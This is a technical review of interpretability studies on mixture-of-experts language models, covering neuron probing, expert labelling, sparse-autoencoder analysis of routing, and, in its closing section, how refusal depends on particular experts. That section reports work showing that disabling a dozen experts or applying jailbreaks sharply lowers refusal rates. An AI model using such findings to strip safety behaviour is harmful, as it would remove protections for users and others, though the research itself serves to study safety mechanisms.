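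*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for personalisation features. Sparse models again outperformed dense ones with similar active parameters, and the gap remained wide at k = 1. The study also measured how well a model separates personalised features from the rest of its activity. By this measure, sparse models did better than dense models of the same family, but Mixtral did worse than a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

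### Is the comparison fair?

The design gives sparse models several advantages unrelated to cleaner neurons. Herbst and colleagues mention that the router filters the tokens first, but they don't work out how this affects the scores. The calculations below follow from the paper's description of its method but don't appear in it.

The best probe comes from a much larger pool in a sparse model. The paper's table of architectures gives these totals:

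| Sparse model | Experts to choose from | Neurons | Dense model | Layers to choose from | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 1.0 million | OLMo-7B | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 4.7 million | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.35 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | 768 | 2.2 million | Ministral-3-3B | 26 | 0.24 million |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 3.7 million | Pythia-12B | 36 | 0.74 million |

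The more probes one tries, the higher the best score will be by chance. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 0.85. A probe on a dense layer has 1,250 test tokens, so its measured accuracy is typically off by about 0.01, and the best of the probes on OLMo-7B's 32 layers will score about 0.87. A probe on an OLMoE expert that receives an eighth of the tokens has only about 156 test tokens, so its measured accuracy is typically off by about 0.03, and the best of 1,024 such probes will score about 0.94.

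Real probes vary in quality and are not independent, so the actual advantage is probably smaller. But many experts do seem to score almost as well as the best one. Herbst and colleagues counted the experts in each layer that scored within 5% of the best, and for some concepts in OLMoE their chart shows as many as roughly 40 of the 64. They also describe no separate set of tokens for choosing the best expert, so they appear to have chosen it using the same test scores they report.

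The filter can also unbalance the test. Suppose an expert receives 1,500 of the 2,500 punctuation tokens but only 100 of the 2,500 others. A probe that labels every token as punctuation then has a precision of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.97, even if the neuron it reads carries no information. Antoine and colleagues found that punctuation was routed very unevenly in Phi-3.5-MoE. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the two groups after filtering. Without it, picking the best expert for each concept would favour experts with samples made up mostly of that concept.

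The score also leaves out examples that the router doesn't send to the expert. An expert might receive a fifth of all code comments and contain a neuron that identifies those perfectly. The neuron's F1 would be 1 on the tokens the expert receives, but no higher than 0.33 over all tokens, because it misses the other four fifths of the comments. The router's filtering is a real part of the model, and it helps someone who reads an expert's neurons, but the high score is then a result of the router and the neuron together.

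Showing that a neuron predicts a concept also falls well short of showing that it responds only to that concept. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that identified two-word phrases almost perfectly in the probing data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a great many unrelated phrases, and one responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but such titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and most of the rest was section titles. The researchers consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because it may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

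The test also covers only the best neurons for each concept. With 58 concepts and k = 1, that is at most 58 of OLMoE's roughly one million neurons. The others could be just as polysemantic as those in a dense model.

The trend with A/N is even weaker evidence, because it comes from only six sparse models, and only Mixtral has a ratio of 0.25. Mixtral also has the fewest experts and by far the largest (14,336 neurons each, against 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), and it was the only model the researchers ran at reduced precision. Chaudhari and colleagues also could not separate routing sparsity from the number and size of experts in their toy models.

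The advantage of sparse models may still be real despite these problems. It appeared in every pair of models, and feature splitting should, if anything, lower the single-neuron scores of models with more neurons. A fairer test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, balance the groups after routing, and count a neuron as inactive on tokens that never reach it. Comparing randomly chosen neurons as well would show whether the result extends beyond the best ones.

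### From neurons to whole experts

If an expert's neurons each represent one concept and the router sends it only related tokens, the whole expert should have a coherent role. Herbst and colleagues call this combination modular monosemanticity. It would greatly reduce the work of interpretation, since OLMoE has a million neurons but only 1,024 experts.

The inference is doubtful even if the probing results are right, since an expert's monosemantic neurons can still represent unrelated concepts. Ye and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that individual experts are polysemantic while the paths through them are monosemantic. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether experts have coherent roles.

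Herbst and colleagues began by finding the text on which each expert has the most effect. They ran two million tokens through the models, in sequences of 32 tokens, each from a different document. They scored each sequence s for expert i by its strongest token:

score(s, Eᵢ) = highest value of gᵢ |Eᵢ(x)| among the tokens in s

Here |Eᵢ(x)| is the length of the expert's output vector and gᵢ is its router weight. If an expert has a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 2 on one token, the value is 0.6. If it has a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 12 on another token, the value is 1.2, so the second token counts for more even though the router gave the expert less weight. Routing counts miss this difference because they ignore the size of the output.

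For each expert, they kept the 40 highest-scoring sequences and gave 20 of them to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with the expert's strongest tokens marked. For each marked token, they also gave the model the three next words that the expert's output made most likely. They then asked it to describe the expert's role in 3 to 12 words.

The same language model then tested the label in a separate step. It received ten of the remaining sequences, along with ten on which other experts in the layer had been active, and classified each of the 20 by whether it fitted the label. If it accepted eight of the expert's ten sequences and two of the others, the F1 score would be 0.8.

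They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, roughly 1,100 experts in all. Most labels scored above 0.8. Qwen3, the sparsest of the three models, had the highest average, with many labels above 0.9.

### Three labelled experts

All three of the experts that Herbst and colleagues describe in detail come from OLMoE.

Expert 17 in layer 15 has the label "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", which scored a perfect 1.0. The expert responds most strongly to symbols such as C, k and H inside formulas, and makes closing braces more likely as the next token.

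Expert 59 in layer 14 handles the rules of role-playing games, and its label scored 0.82. It mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but makes "raid", "spell" and "dungeon" more likely. For instance, it raises the probability of "dungeon" after "go into" in a passage about a game.

After a closer look, Herbst and colleagues concluded that expert 60 in layer 9 detects patterns of letters, even though its label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", had scored 0.88. The expert responds to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa", which are common in transliterated names, and promotes similar-looking fragments. One of its strongest examples contains the website name "GuruFocus.com". A label can therefore score highly on the test and still describe the expert's function wrongly.

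### What a good label score shows

The 40 sequences are the strongest of about 62,500, or fewer than one in 1,500. They contain only 1,280 tokens, whereas an OLMoE expert would receive around 250,000 of the two million tokens if tokens were divided evenly among experts. The ten held-out sequences come from the same 40, so the score tests whether the label fits other extreme examples, not whether it describes the tokens the expert usually processes.

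The strongest-activating examples can be much more uniform than typical ones. Gurnee and colleagues warn that anyone who looked only at the 20 strongest examples for one of their neurons would miss most of what activates it.

The scoring also penalises vague labels less than narrow ones. A label broad enough to fit all 20 sequences scores 0.67, while a label that fits one of the expert's ten sequences and none of the others scores 0.18. In the five failures that the paper analyses, the labels were too narrow or emphasised the wrong feature. One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE promotes ordinary verbs, but several of its examples contained words such as "defeat" and "prevail", so its label covered only verbs of achievement and scored 0.18.

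Many of the labels are vague. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 12 of the 64 labels begin with "Mid-word" and eight more with "Sub-word". One expert is labelled "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms" and another "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". Such labels may be accurate, but they hardly distinguish one expert from the next.

The paper reports no comparable labels for dense layers or random groups of neurons. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the experts' coherence and how much from a capable language model's ability to find something in common among any 20 strong examples.

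### The trigger-and-target test

A label might describe an expert's input well even if the expert has no effect on the output. Herbst and colleagues therefore used the labels to predict what experts would do on new text. They chose ten experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 short texts from the label alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each text had a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

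They then multiplied the weighted output of each expert in the layer by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into word scores. This gave an estimate of how much each expert contributed directly to the target's score.

In most of the texts written for an expert, that expert was among the top eight contributors to the target, and sometimes it was first. As a control, the researchers tested the same experts on texts written for other experts. In about 80% of those cases, the expert did not receive the token.

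The 80% is no better than chance. OLMoE selects eight of 64 experts for each token, so if the router used experts evenly, each would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens, whatever their content. Being among the top eight also adds little information, because almost any expert the router selects will be in the top eight.

The router consistently selected the experts on texts written for them, whereas each expert would be selected 12.5% of the time if all were used evenly. The labels therefore help predict when an expert will be active, but the information they give can be limited. For example, the test texts for expert 60 included "Tokyo, Japan" and "Narendra Modi", which would fit a detector of letter patterns as well as a detector of Asian names.

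Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they measured contributions without removing or changing any expert. The method also leaves out the indirect effects an expert has through later layers' processing of its output. These could be large for an expert in layer 4 of a 16-layer model.

### Are experts task specialists?

Herbst and colleagues use the labels to distinguish four roles. Morphological experts join pieces of words, such as the endings of chemical names. Syntactic experts continue grammatical patterns, for example after "and" or "or". Semantic experts handle areas of knowledge, and operational experts enforce formatting, as the LaTeX expert does. The roles appear roughly in this order from the early layers to the late ones. They accept that the semantic experts come close to being domain experts. One in layer 4 of OLMoE handles mostly patents and legal documents,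 and one in layer 44 of Qwen3 handles the administrative geography of Iran.

To support the claim without relying on labels, they devised a specialisation score. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of words with similar output vectors, using 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters. For each expert they calculated P, the share of its tokens in each cluster, and compared it with Q, the average for all experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

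S = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2, so S is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. They calculated one version of S from the tokens an expert receives and another from the words its output promotes.

| OLMoE expert | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
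|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Letter patterns | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Experts in the late layers had much higher output scores with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues reason that a domain specialist should score high even with a few broad clusters, while a task specialist should score high only with many fine ones. They conclude that late-layer experts are mainly task specialists.

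But scores of this kind tend to rise as the clusters get finer, whatever the experts do. Suppose a language has only four words, "bee", "honey", "judge" and "court", all equally common, and an expert receives only "bee" and "judge", equally often. With two clusters, one for insects and one for law, the expert's tokens are split evenly between them, as the layer's are, so its score is 0. With a separate cluster for each word, the same expert scores 0.31.

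Dividing clusters further can never lower the divergence, because differences that cancel out within a broad cluster become visible in finer ones. The paper's clusterings are separate, so the 5,000 clusters aren't exact subdivisions of the 1,000. Scores still tend to rise with more clusters, but they can fall slightly. For example, the letter-pattern expert's input score fell from 0.186 with 1,000 clusters to 0.176 with 5,000.

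Herbst and colleagues do subtract a random baseline, which is the expected score for an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer average. This corrects for small samples, in which some clusters are over-represented by chance. It doesn't correct for the effect in the example, where the difference between the expert and the layer is real at the level of words. With a large sample, the baseline in that example is close to zero for both clusterings, so the corrected scores are still 0 and 0.31.

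The correction is also small in practice. For c clusters and n tokens, the baseline is approximately

(c − 1) / (8 n ln 2)

The analysis covered a million tokens, so an average OLMoE expert would receive 125,000. With 5,000 clusters, this gives a baseline of about 0.007, a small fraction of the scores in the table. The true effect of chance is probably larger, because the formula assumes that tokens are independent, and tokens from the same document are not.

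The example also shows that the score can't distinguish one narrow task from several. An expert for "bee" and "judge" has no single task, yet its score is also low with broad clusters and high with fine ones. Superposed specialisation, the rival account that *RouterInterp* proposes, would produce the same pattern.

The broad clusters are a poor test of domain specialisation. Herbst and colleagues expected them to capture topics such as biology, but their only example from the ten-cluster version consists of word stems, including "analys", "walked" and "determ". In their other examples, topics such as economics and computing first appear with 1,000 clusters. An expert for economics could score low with ten clusters simply because none of them corresponds to economics.

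The input version has a similar limitation because it sorts tokens by identity and ignores their context. The role-playing expert has a low input score because it receives mostly words like "and" and "of", even though they come from text about games. An expert that processed every "the" in legal documents and no others would also look unspecialised.

The difference between an expert's input and output scores is somewhat better evidence. With 5,000 clusters in both cases, the LaTeX expert scores 0.065 on input and 0.349 on output. This fits an expert that receives a wide range of tokens and promotes a narrow set. But these two scores are not fully comparable either, because all experts receive many common words, which pulls their input scores towards zero.

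The detailed examples show that some experts have a recognisable, narrow function. The score doesn't show that most experts do, or that each expert has only one.

### The limits that the authors set

Herbst and colleagues expect some superposition to remain within experts, and possibly between them, and do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. They lacked the computing resources to test the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but expect their findings to hold because those models have similar routing sparsity. DeepSeek-V3 is actually sparser than any model they tested, with half the A/N of the sparsest.

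In a summary for general readers, Herbst and colleagues suggest that the trend towards sparser routing is making AI "more transparent by design". In the paper's more cautious impact statement, they warn that a short label can hide how far an expert's behaviour depends on the prompt, on peculiarities of the dataset or on other experts. They advise readers to treat labels as tentative, to test them by disabling experts and trying unfamiliar kinds of text, and not to rely on interpretability alone as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that tracing a function to particular experts could help someone bypass a model's safety behaviour.

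## Explaining routing with sparse autoencoder features

Herbst and colleagues labelled experts by the text on which each expert's output is strongest, but this text is only a tiny part of what an expert processes. To explain why the router selects an expert at all, we need to find what in the hidden state raises that expert's score. The individual entries of the hidden state help little, because features share directions in it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites the hidden state as a few active features, many of which a person can interpret.

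### From a hidden state to a few features

An SAE compares the hidden state x with a long list of learned directions, one per feature, and keeps only the s best matches. It then tries to rebuild x from those matches alone:

z = the s largest entries of W_enc(x − b) + c, with zeros elsewhere

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z holds the feature activations, x̂ is the rebuilt hidden state, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error |x − x̂|². Since the SAE can use only s features for each token, this error is lowest when each feature represents something that recurs in text.

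The earlier example of superposition had three features in a plane, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has learned these directions, with no offsets and s = 1. The hidden state (−1, 1.73) matches them with strengths −1, 2 and −1. The SAE keeps only the 2 and correctly rebuilds the hidden state as twice the second direction. Only one feature is active, even though both entries of the hidden state are non-zero.

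Real SAEs are much larger. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde used public SAEs with 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b, whose hidden state has 2,880 entries. About 64 or 128 of these features are active per token, depending on the setting. For OLMoE they trained their own SAEs, with 32,768 features and 32 active per token. The features don't come with labels, so a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. One feature in gpt-oss-20b is active on "bruised", "blister" and similar words for injuries, and another on "diode" and "resistor". The rebuilt vectors are approximate. In gpt-oss-20b, the setting with about 128 active features loses between 4% and 19% of the variation in the hidden states, depending on the layer.

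### Predicting the router's choice

If SAE features capture what the router responds to, they should predict which experts it selects. Lasy and colleagues tested this by training one logistic regression per expert on the SAE features of about a million tokens, then comparing the results with predictions from other information. Two of the comparisons used only the largest entries of the hidden state, as many as the SAE had active features. One took these entries from the original hidden state, the other after rotating it to its directions of greatest variation. The table gives the average F1 score over experts.

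| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest entries | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Largest entries after rotation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SAE features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

A classifier that always predicts "selected" would score about 0.22, because each expert processes an eighth of the tokens on average. Token identity predicts routing poorly in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, which is further evidence against Xue and colleagues' conclusion from OpenMoE.

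The SAE did less well at layers 4 and 16 than at layer 12, though. At layer 4 it scored 0.57, barely above the 0.54 from two tokens. At layer 16 it scored only 0.44, below the 0.56 from the largest entries of the hidden state. Layer 16 is also where the SAE reconstructs hidden states worst.

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.73 means that the classifier misses 27% of an expert's selections and that 27% of its positive predictions are wrong. Errors in the SAEs explain some of this. The SAEs also read the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards, so the SAEs miss whatever attention adds in that layer. Chance in the routing can't explain the classifier's mistakes, because the router computes its scores directly from the hidden state.

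Predicting routing well takes many features. The score at layer 12 was 0.19 with only the strongest feature on each token, 0.63 with 32 features, and 0.73 with 128. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that each expert handles several distinct concepts. But 32 features about medicine would give the same pattern as 32 about unrelated things, so the number of features doesn't show what an expert specialises in.

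### One subject or many

*RouterInterp* contrasts two hypotheses about what experts specialise in. Under domain specialisation, an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under superposed specialisation, it handles a set of narrow, largely unrelated topics, such as injuries, electronic components and the endings of brand names.

Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so some experts must handle several. If each of the 131,072 SAE features in gpt-oss-20b were a topic, each expert in a layer of 32 would handle 4,096 on average. The argument is certainly right, but it holds under both hypotheses, since all 4,096 topics could concern medicine. It also applies only to single experts, while the router selects four at a time. There are 35,960 possible sets of four, so a set can be more specific than any of its members.

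A linear router can easily match unrelated topics to the same expert. Suppose the hidden state contains (1, 0) for "bruised" and (0, 1) for "diode". An expert whose router row is (1, 1) scores 1 on either word. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training would favour such rows.

One is interference, which occurs between topics that share an expert's neurons only when both are present on the same token. Hardly any token is about both bruises and diodes, but "hepatitis" is about both anatomy and disease. An expert can therefore store unrelated topics in the same neurons with little interference. This agrees with the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, in which features compete for space only with others in the same expert. There, the experts that represented more features cleanly were generally used less on arbitrary inputs and much more when their features were present. Lasy and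 colleagues reply that an expert can represent all its features cleanly even if they come from unrelated topics.

Other factors favour grouping related topics in the same expert. Related topics may need some of the same computation, so an expert that handles anatomy could take on diseases with few extra neurons. Similar hidden states also get similar router scores, which tends to send related tokens to the same experts. The interference argument shows that mixing unrelated topics has a benefit, but not that this benefit outweighs these factors.

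The other reason is load balancing, which spreads every subject over all the experts when it is done within small batches, as in the batch-size experiments of Qiu and colleagues. But the tokens an expert receives from each subject could still be related. One expert might process the commas in both law and chemistry texts, which would be a coherent specialisation unrelated to subject matter.

### The cluster test

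To find out which hypothesis fits better, Lasy and colleagues listed the features that most strongly led the router to select each expert. They began with the margin, which is the expert's score minus the score it must exceed to be selected. In the earlier worked example, four experts have the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and two are active. Expert 2 stays active as long as its score is higher than expert 3's, so its margin is 1 − 0 = 1. Removing a feature that contributes 1.2 to this margin lowers it to −0.2, and the router selects expert 3 instead.

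They estimated every active feature's contribution to the margin and set negative values to zero. They then took the average on tokens where the router selected the expert and subtracted the average on tokens where it did not, so a feature that raises the router's score for the expert on all text scores low. Finally, they assigned each feature to only one expert, usually the one for which it scored highest, and kept the top 20 features for each expert.

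A language model wrote a short label for every feature. Another model turned the labels into vectors, and a standard clustering method sorted the vectors by meaning into about 50 groups. The test result is the number of groups that an expert's 20 features fall into.

*RouterInterp* predicts one cluster under domain specialisation and close to 20 under superposed specialisation. For comparison, it calculates what random assignment would give with 50 clusters of equal size. One random feature misses a given cluster with probability 49/50, or 0.98, and 20 features all miss it with probability 0.98²⁰, or 0.668. The expected number of occupied clusters is therefore

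50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 50 × 0.332 ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts have some thematic coherence but mostly cover unrelated topics.

### Is one cluster the right prediction?

One cluster is too strict a standard for domain specialisation. In both models the average expert processes an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were topics with equal shares of the text, even a perfectly coherent expert would have to cover about six of them. Twenty features spread evenly over six clusters would occupy 5.8 on average. The measured 11.3 is well above that, which is still evidence of mixing, but it is about halfway between the values expected for a broad domain expert and for random assignment.

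The figure for random assignment may be wrong too, because clusters of text labels are rarely equal in size. If ten of the 50 clusters contained 80% of the features, 20 random features would occupy only 11.9 clusters on average. The experts' features would then look almost randomly assigned. Shuffling the actual features among the experts and counting the clusters again would give a better baseline than the formula.

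The rule that each feature goes to only one expert can also change the count. The router in gpt-oss-20b sends "bruised" to four experts, but the feature for injuries appears on one expert's list at most. Suppose four experts specialise in medicine, and one of them has the highest score on every medical feature. That expert gets all the medical features, and the other three lists fill up with the remaining features, which may be unrelated. Each of those three lists would then seem to have no common subject, even though the experts specialise in medicine. The rule could also lower the count, by keeping widely shared features such as punctuation off most lists. A second count without the rule would show which effect is larger.

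Finally, the clusters group labels by meaning, but an expert's features could share a function even if their labels differ in meaning. Closing a brace in LaTeX, closing a tag in HTML and ending a list in Python might fall into clusters for mathematics, web design and programming, so an expert that does all three would occupy three clusters while performing one operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the processing they need, but suggest that the second may be the more productive idea. If experts do group tokens by processing, an expert could specialise in one task and still have a high cluster count.

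The same study also found that, on 16 parts of the Pile, most experts in gpt-oss-20b received each part's tokens at or below the rate at which those tokens occur in the corpus. This is evidence against experts for domains such as code or biomedical papers. It is limited in a similar way, because it doesn't rule out divisions that cut across such sources.

### Specialisation over the course of training

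*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, a paper at ICML 2026, also uses SAE features to measure specialisation. It introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which the abstract describes only in general terms, as a measure of how far experts specialise by meaning. According to the abstract, specialisation changes direction during training and does not keep increasing as models improve. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal amount, but a pattern over training can't establish that, because much else changes between checkpoints. Establishing it would require training otherwise identical models with different degrees of specialisation, as Li and colleagues did on a small scale with subject labels.

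*Output Dilution* (2026) appears to contradict the finding that specialisation changes. It used a separate probe for moral content in each expert at 11 checkpoints of OLMoE. After 0.4% of training, the probes in the best layer already averaged 92% accuracy. Accuracy was almost equal across experts at every checkpoint, with a Gini coefficient of at most 0.03 in any layer.

But all experts in a layer receive the same hidden state, so if it contains moral content, probes on most experts may detect that content, however the experts process it.

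### Describing routing in words

A list of features is hard to read, so *RouterInterp* uses a language model to turn it into a description. For each of an expert's top 45 features, the model receives passages in which the feature was active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it selected other experts instead. Comparing them helps to distinguish what gets routed to the expert from what activates the feature. The model then writes a single description that covers all the patterns it finds.

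The description of one randomly chosen expert, expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, lists physical injuries, punctuation and formatting in technical text, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components. Descriptions of other experts combine C++ preprocessor directives with spices, or medical conditions with electronic components.

A second language model tested each description on 100 new passages. The router had selected the expert for at least one token in 15 of the passages and for none in the other 85. The table shows the average F1 scores.

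| Source of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Label written from the expert's strongest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Description written from SAE features | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Answering "selected" every time would score 0.26. In gpt-oss-20b, with 64 active features, the descriptions had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.47. For a typical expert, the second model would therefore find about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 85. So the descriptions contain information about routing, but a model using them misses about a third of the positive passages, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

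The test may also be easier than ordinary use. If an expert received an eighth of all tokens, independently of context, it would be absent from only about 1.4% of 32-token passages. Passages that never use the expert are therefore likely to be unusual, and easier to recognise than a nearby token that the router sent to other experts.

The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. *RouterInterp* gives a headline figure of about 65% over the token list for gpt-oss-20b, while the abstract on its ICML page gives 57% and an earlier ICLR abstract gives 77%. The token list involves no language model. Two baselines that do use one, either to summarise frequent pairs of tokens or to read whole passages without an SAE, each scored 0.417, and the SAE features improved on that by only 18%.

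Greater accuracy also requires longer descriptions. Going from 25 features to 45 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised the score by only about 0.03. The descriptions list the expert's uses without giving a simple rule that explains them.

### What selects an expert and what the expert adds

The middle row of the table shows an independent test of Herbst and colleagues' labelling method. Most of their labels scored above 0.8 in their own test, compared with the 0.38 and 0.31 here. Part of the gap comes from differences in scoring, because half of their test passages were positive and their scorer accepted looser matches. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels scored zero in the independent test because they were too narrow.

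These labels were also never meant to predict every selection. If an expert produces its largest outputs when closing LaTeX brackets, "closes LaTeX brackets" may accurately label its strongest examples, but the router can still select it in hundreds of other contexts where its output is smaller. The task-specialist account of an expert's largest outputs and the superposed account of all its selections can therefore both be right.

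Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, applied SAEs to the output side. They trained them on what a mixture-of-experts layer adds to the hidden state in Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum over the active experts, so the activation of any feature splits exactly into one part per expert, plus a constant:

activation of feature k = Σᵢ gᵢ (wₖ · Eᵢ(x)) + constant

Here wₖ is the feature's row in the encoder. In the earlier worked example, experts 1 and 2 have router weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 2). For a feature with the row (1, 2), expert 1 contributes 0.73 and expert 2 contributes 0.27 × 4 = 1.08, so expert 2 supplies about 60% of the activation even though it has only 27% of the router weight.

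In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its activation on average, while the largest router weight was only 23%. Some of this difference would arise by chance. If two experts have equal weights and their outputs happen to match a feature with strengths 1 and 3, the larger share is 75%, even if neither expert generally contributes more to that feature. Averages over the whole corpus are better evidence of specialisation. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the feature's activation, averaged over the corpus. In each of the three layers they studied, 57% to 62% of the million or so features had exactly one dominant expert. Most pairs of experts shared almost none of the features they dominated.

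Some experts were surprisingly coherent. A language model judged that 86.7% of the features sampled from one expert's set concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. Most of a second expert's features concerned web pages, and most of a third's concerned geometry. These topics are narrower than the domains in most routing counts but broader than a single operation, so they fit neither the strict domain account nor the task account very well.

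Other experts in the same layer look superposed. One is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", another "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and a third "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". At least a dozen of the 128 labels combine themes with no obvious connection. The true number is probably higher, because labels could be at most nine words long and the language model was told to ignore rare themes.

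So experts seem more coherent in what they add than in what leads the router to select them, but the two studies don't isolate that difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, which could by itself make each expert narrower. Even in layer 30, the SAE misses a quarter of the variation in the output. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same layer and check whether the features that lead the router to select an expert match the features the expert then produces.

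Expert 10 in layer 30 is labelled "refusal constructions and safety request framing". It seems to supply much of the activation of refusal-related features, but the label doesn't show that refusal depends on this expert. Lasy and colleagues point out that an apparent specialist in one behaviour can have many other roles, and that blocking it would disrupt those too.

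## Where refusal sits in a sparse model

An expert labelled "refusal constructions and safety request framing", like the one in Qwen3-30B-A3B, could be connected with refusal in several ways. The model may use it more on harmful requests. Its output may carry information about harm. Or the model's refusals may depend on it, in which case disabling it would make the model answer requests it now refuses. Any one of these can be true without the others.

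### Use, information and dependence

Suppose an expert specialises in the names of chemicals. Harmful requests mention poisons and explosives more often than ordinary questions do, so the model will use this expert more on harmful requests. A probe on its output may also distinguish harmful from harmless requests quite well. Yet the model might refuse just as often if the expert were removed. Conversely, an expert that the model uses equally on every prompt will not stand out in a routing count, but its output could still cause the model to refuse. Shared experts process every token, so any effect they have on refusal must come from their output and will not show up in a routing count.

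| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the expert more on harmful requests | Routing counts on harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic, length and style | A difference in subject or wording |
| The expert carries information about harm | A probe on its output, tested on prompts from new sources and compared with probes on equally busy experts | Information in the hidden state that every expert receives |
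| Refusal depends on the expert | Fewer refusals when the expert is disabled, compared with disabling equally busy experts, and a check that other abilities survive | General damage to the model |

Detecting harm is also different from producing a refusal. A model can detect a harmful request and still comply, and it can refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. An expert that detects harm should respond to harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them, while an expert that produces refusals should be involved whenever the model refuses. Researchers can't separate the two roles with ordinary test prompts, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. They also need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

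### When harmful and harmless prompts match

Much of the difference in routing between harmful and harmless prompts may come from their subject matter. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests with harmless ones that had the same topic and structure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their routing was 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for randomly paired prompts, so matching removed more than half of the difference. The remaining 0.10 needn't be due to harm, since matched prompts still differ in some of their words. Comparing pairs of harmless prompts matched in the same way would show how much divergence different words produce alone.

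Zhang and colleagues also tested whether routing depends on the response. They gave three models the same harmful request, followed once by a prewritten refusal and once by a prewritten compliant answer. Routing differed less between these two continuations than between refusals of two different requests. They then changed harmless coding and translation requests so that the model would refuse. This shifted the routing only slightly, with divergences of 0.03 for coding and 0.01 for translation, much less than switching between coding and translation did. They conclude that routing mainly reflects what a request is about, and that a model can refuse or comply using largely the same experts.

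These are averages, though, which can hide a large change in a few experts. If a dozen of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B switched from constant use to none, the average would hardly change. The results are good evidence against a separate route for refusals, but they don't rule out a small number of safety-relevant experts.

### Disabling 12 of 6,144 experts

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) claim in *SAFEx* to have found such experts in four chat models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-MoE 16B and Mixtral 8x7B. They divide the experts into detection experts, which recognise harmful content, and control experts, which make the model respond safely, usually by refusing. When a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, the detection experts should stay active, but the control experts should become inactive.

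To test the detection experts, the researchers trained probes on the experts' outputs to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. In all the models shown, these probes were more accurate than probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. But detection experts are heavily used by definition, and the random ones may not be. A probe has few outputs to learn from if the router rarely selects its expert, so the gap in accuracy may partly reflect how often the experts are used. The moral-content probes in *Output Dilution* also suggest this, since they worked about equally well on every expert.

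To test the control experts, the researchers disabled them and measured how often the models refused harmful requests. The last column shows the refusal rate under jailbreaks with all experts enabled.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall in percentage points | Refusal rate under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 | 45.2% |
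| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 | 52.0% |
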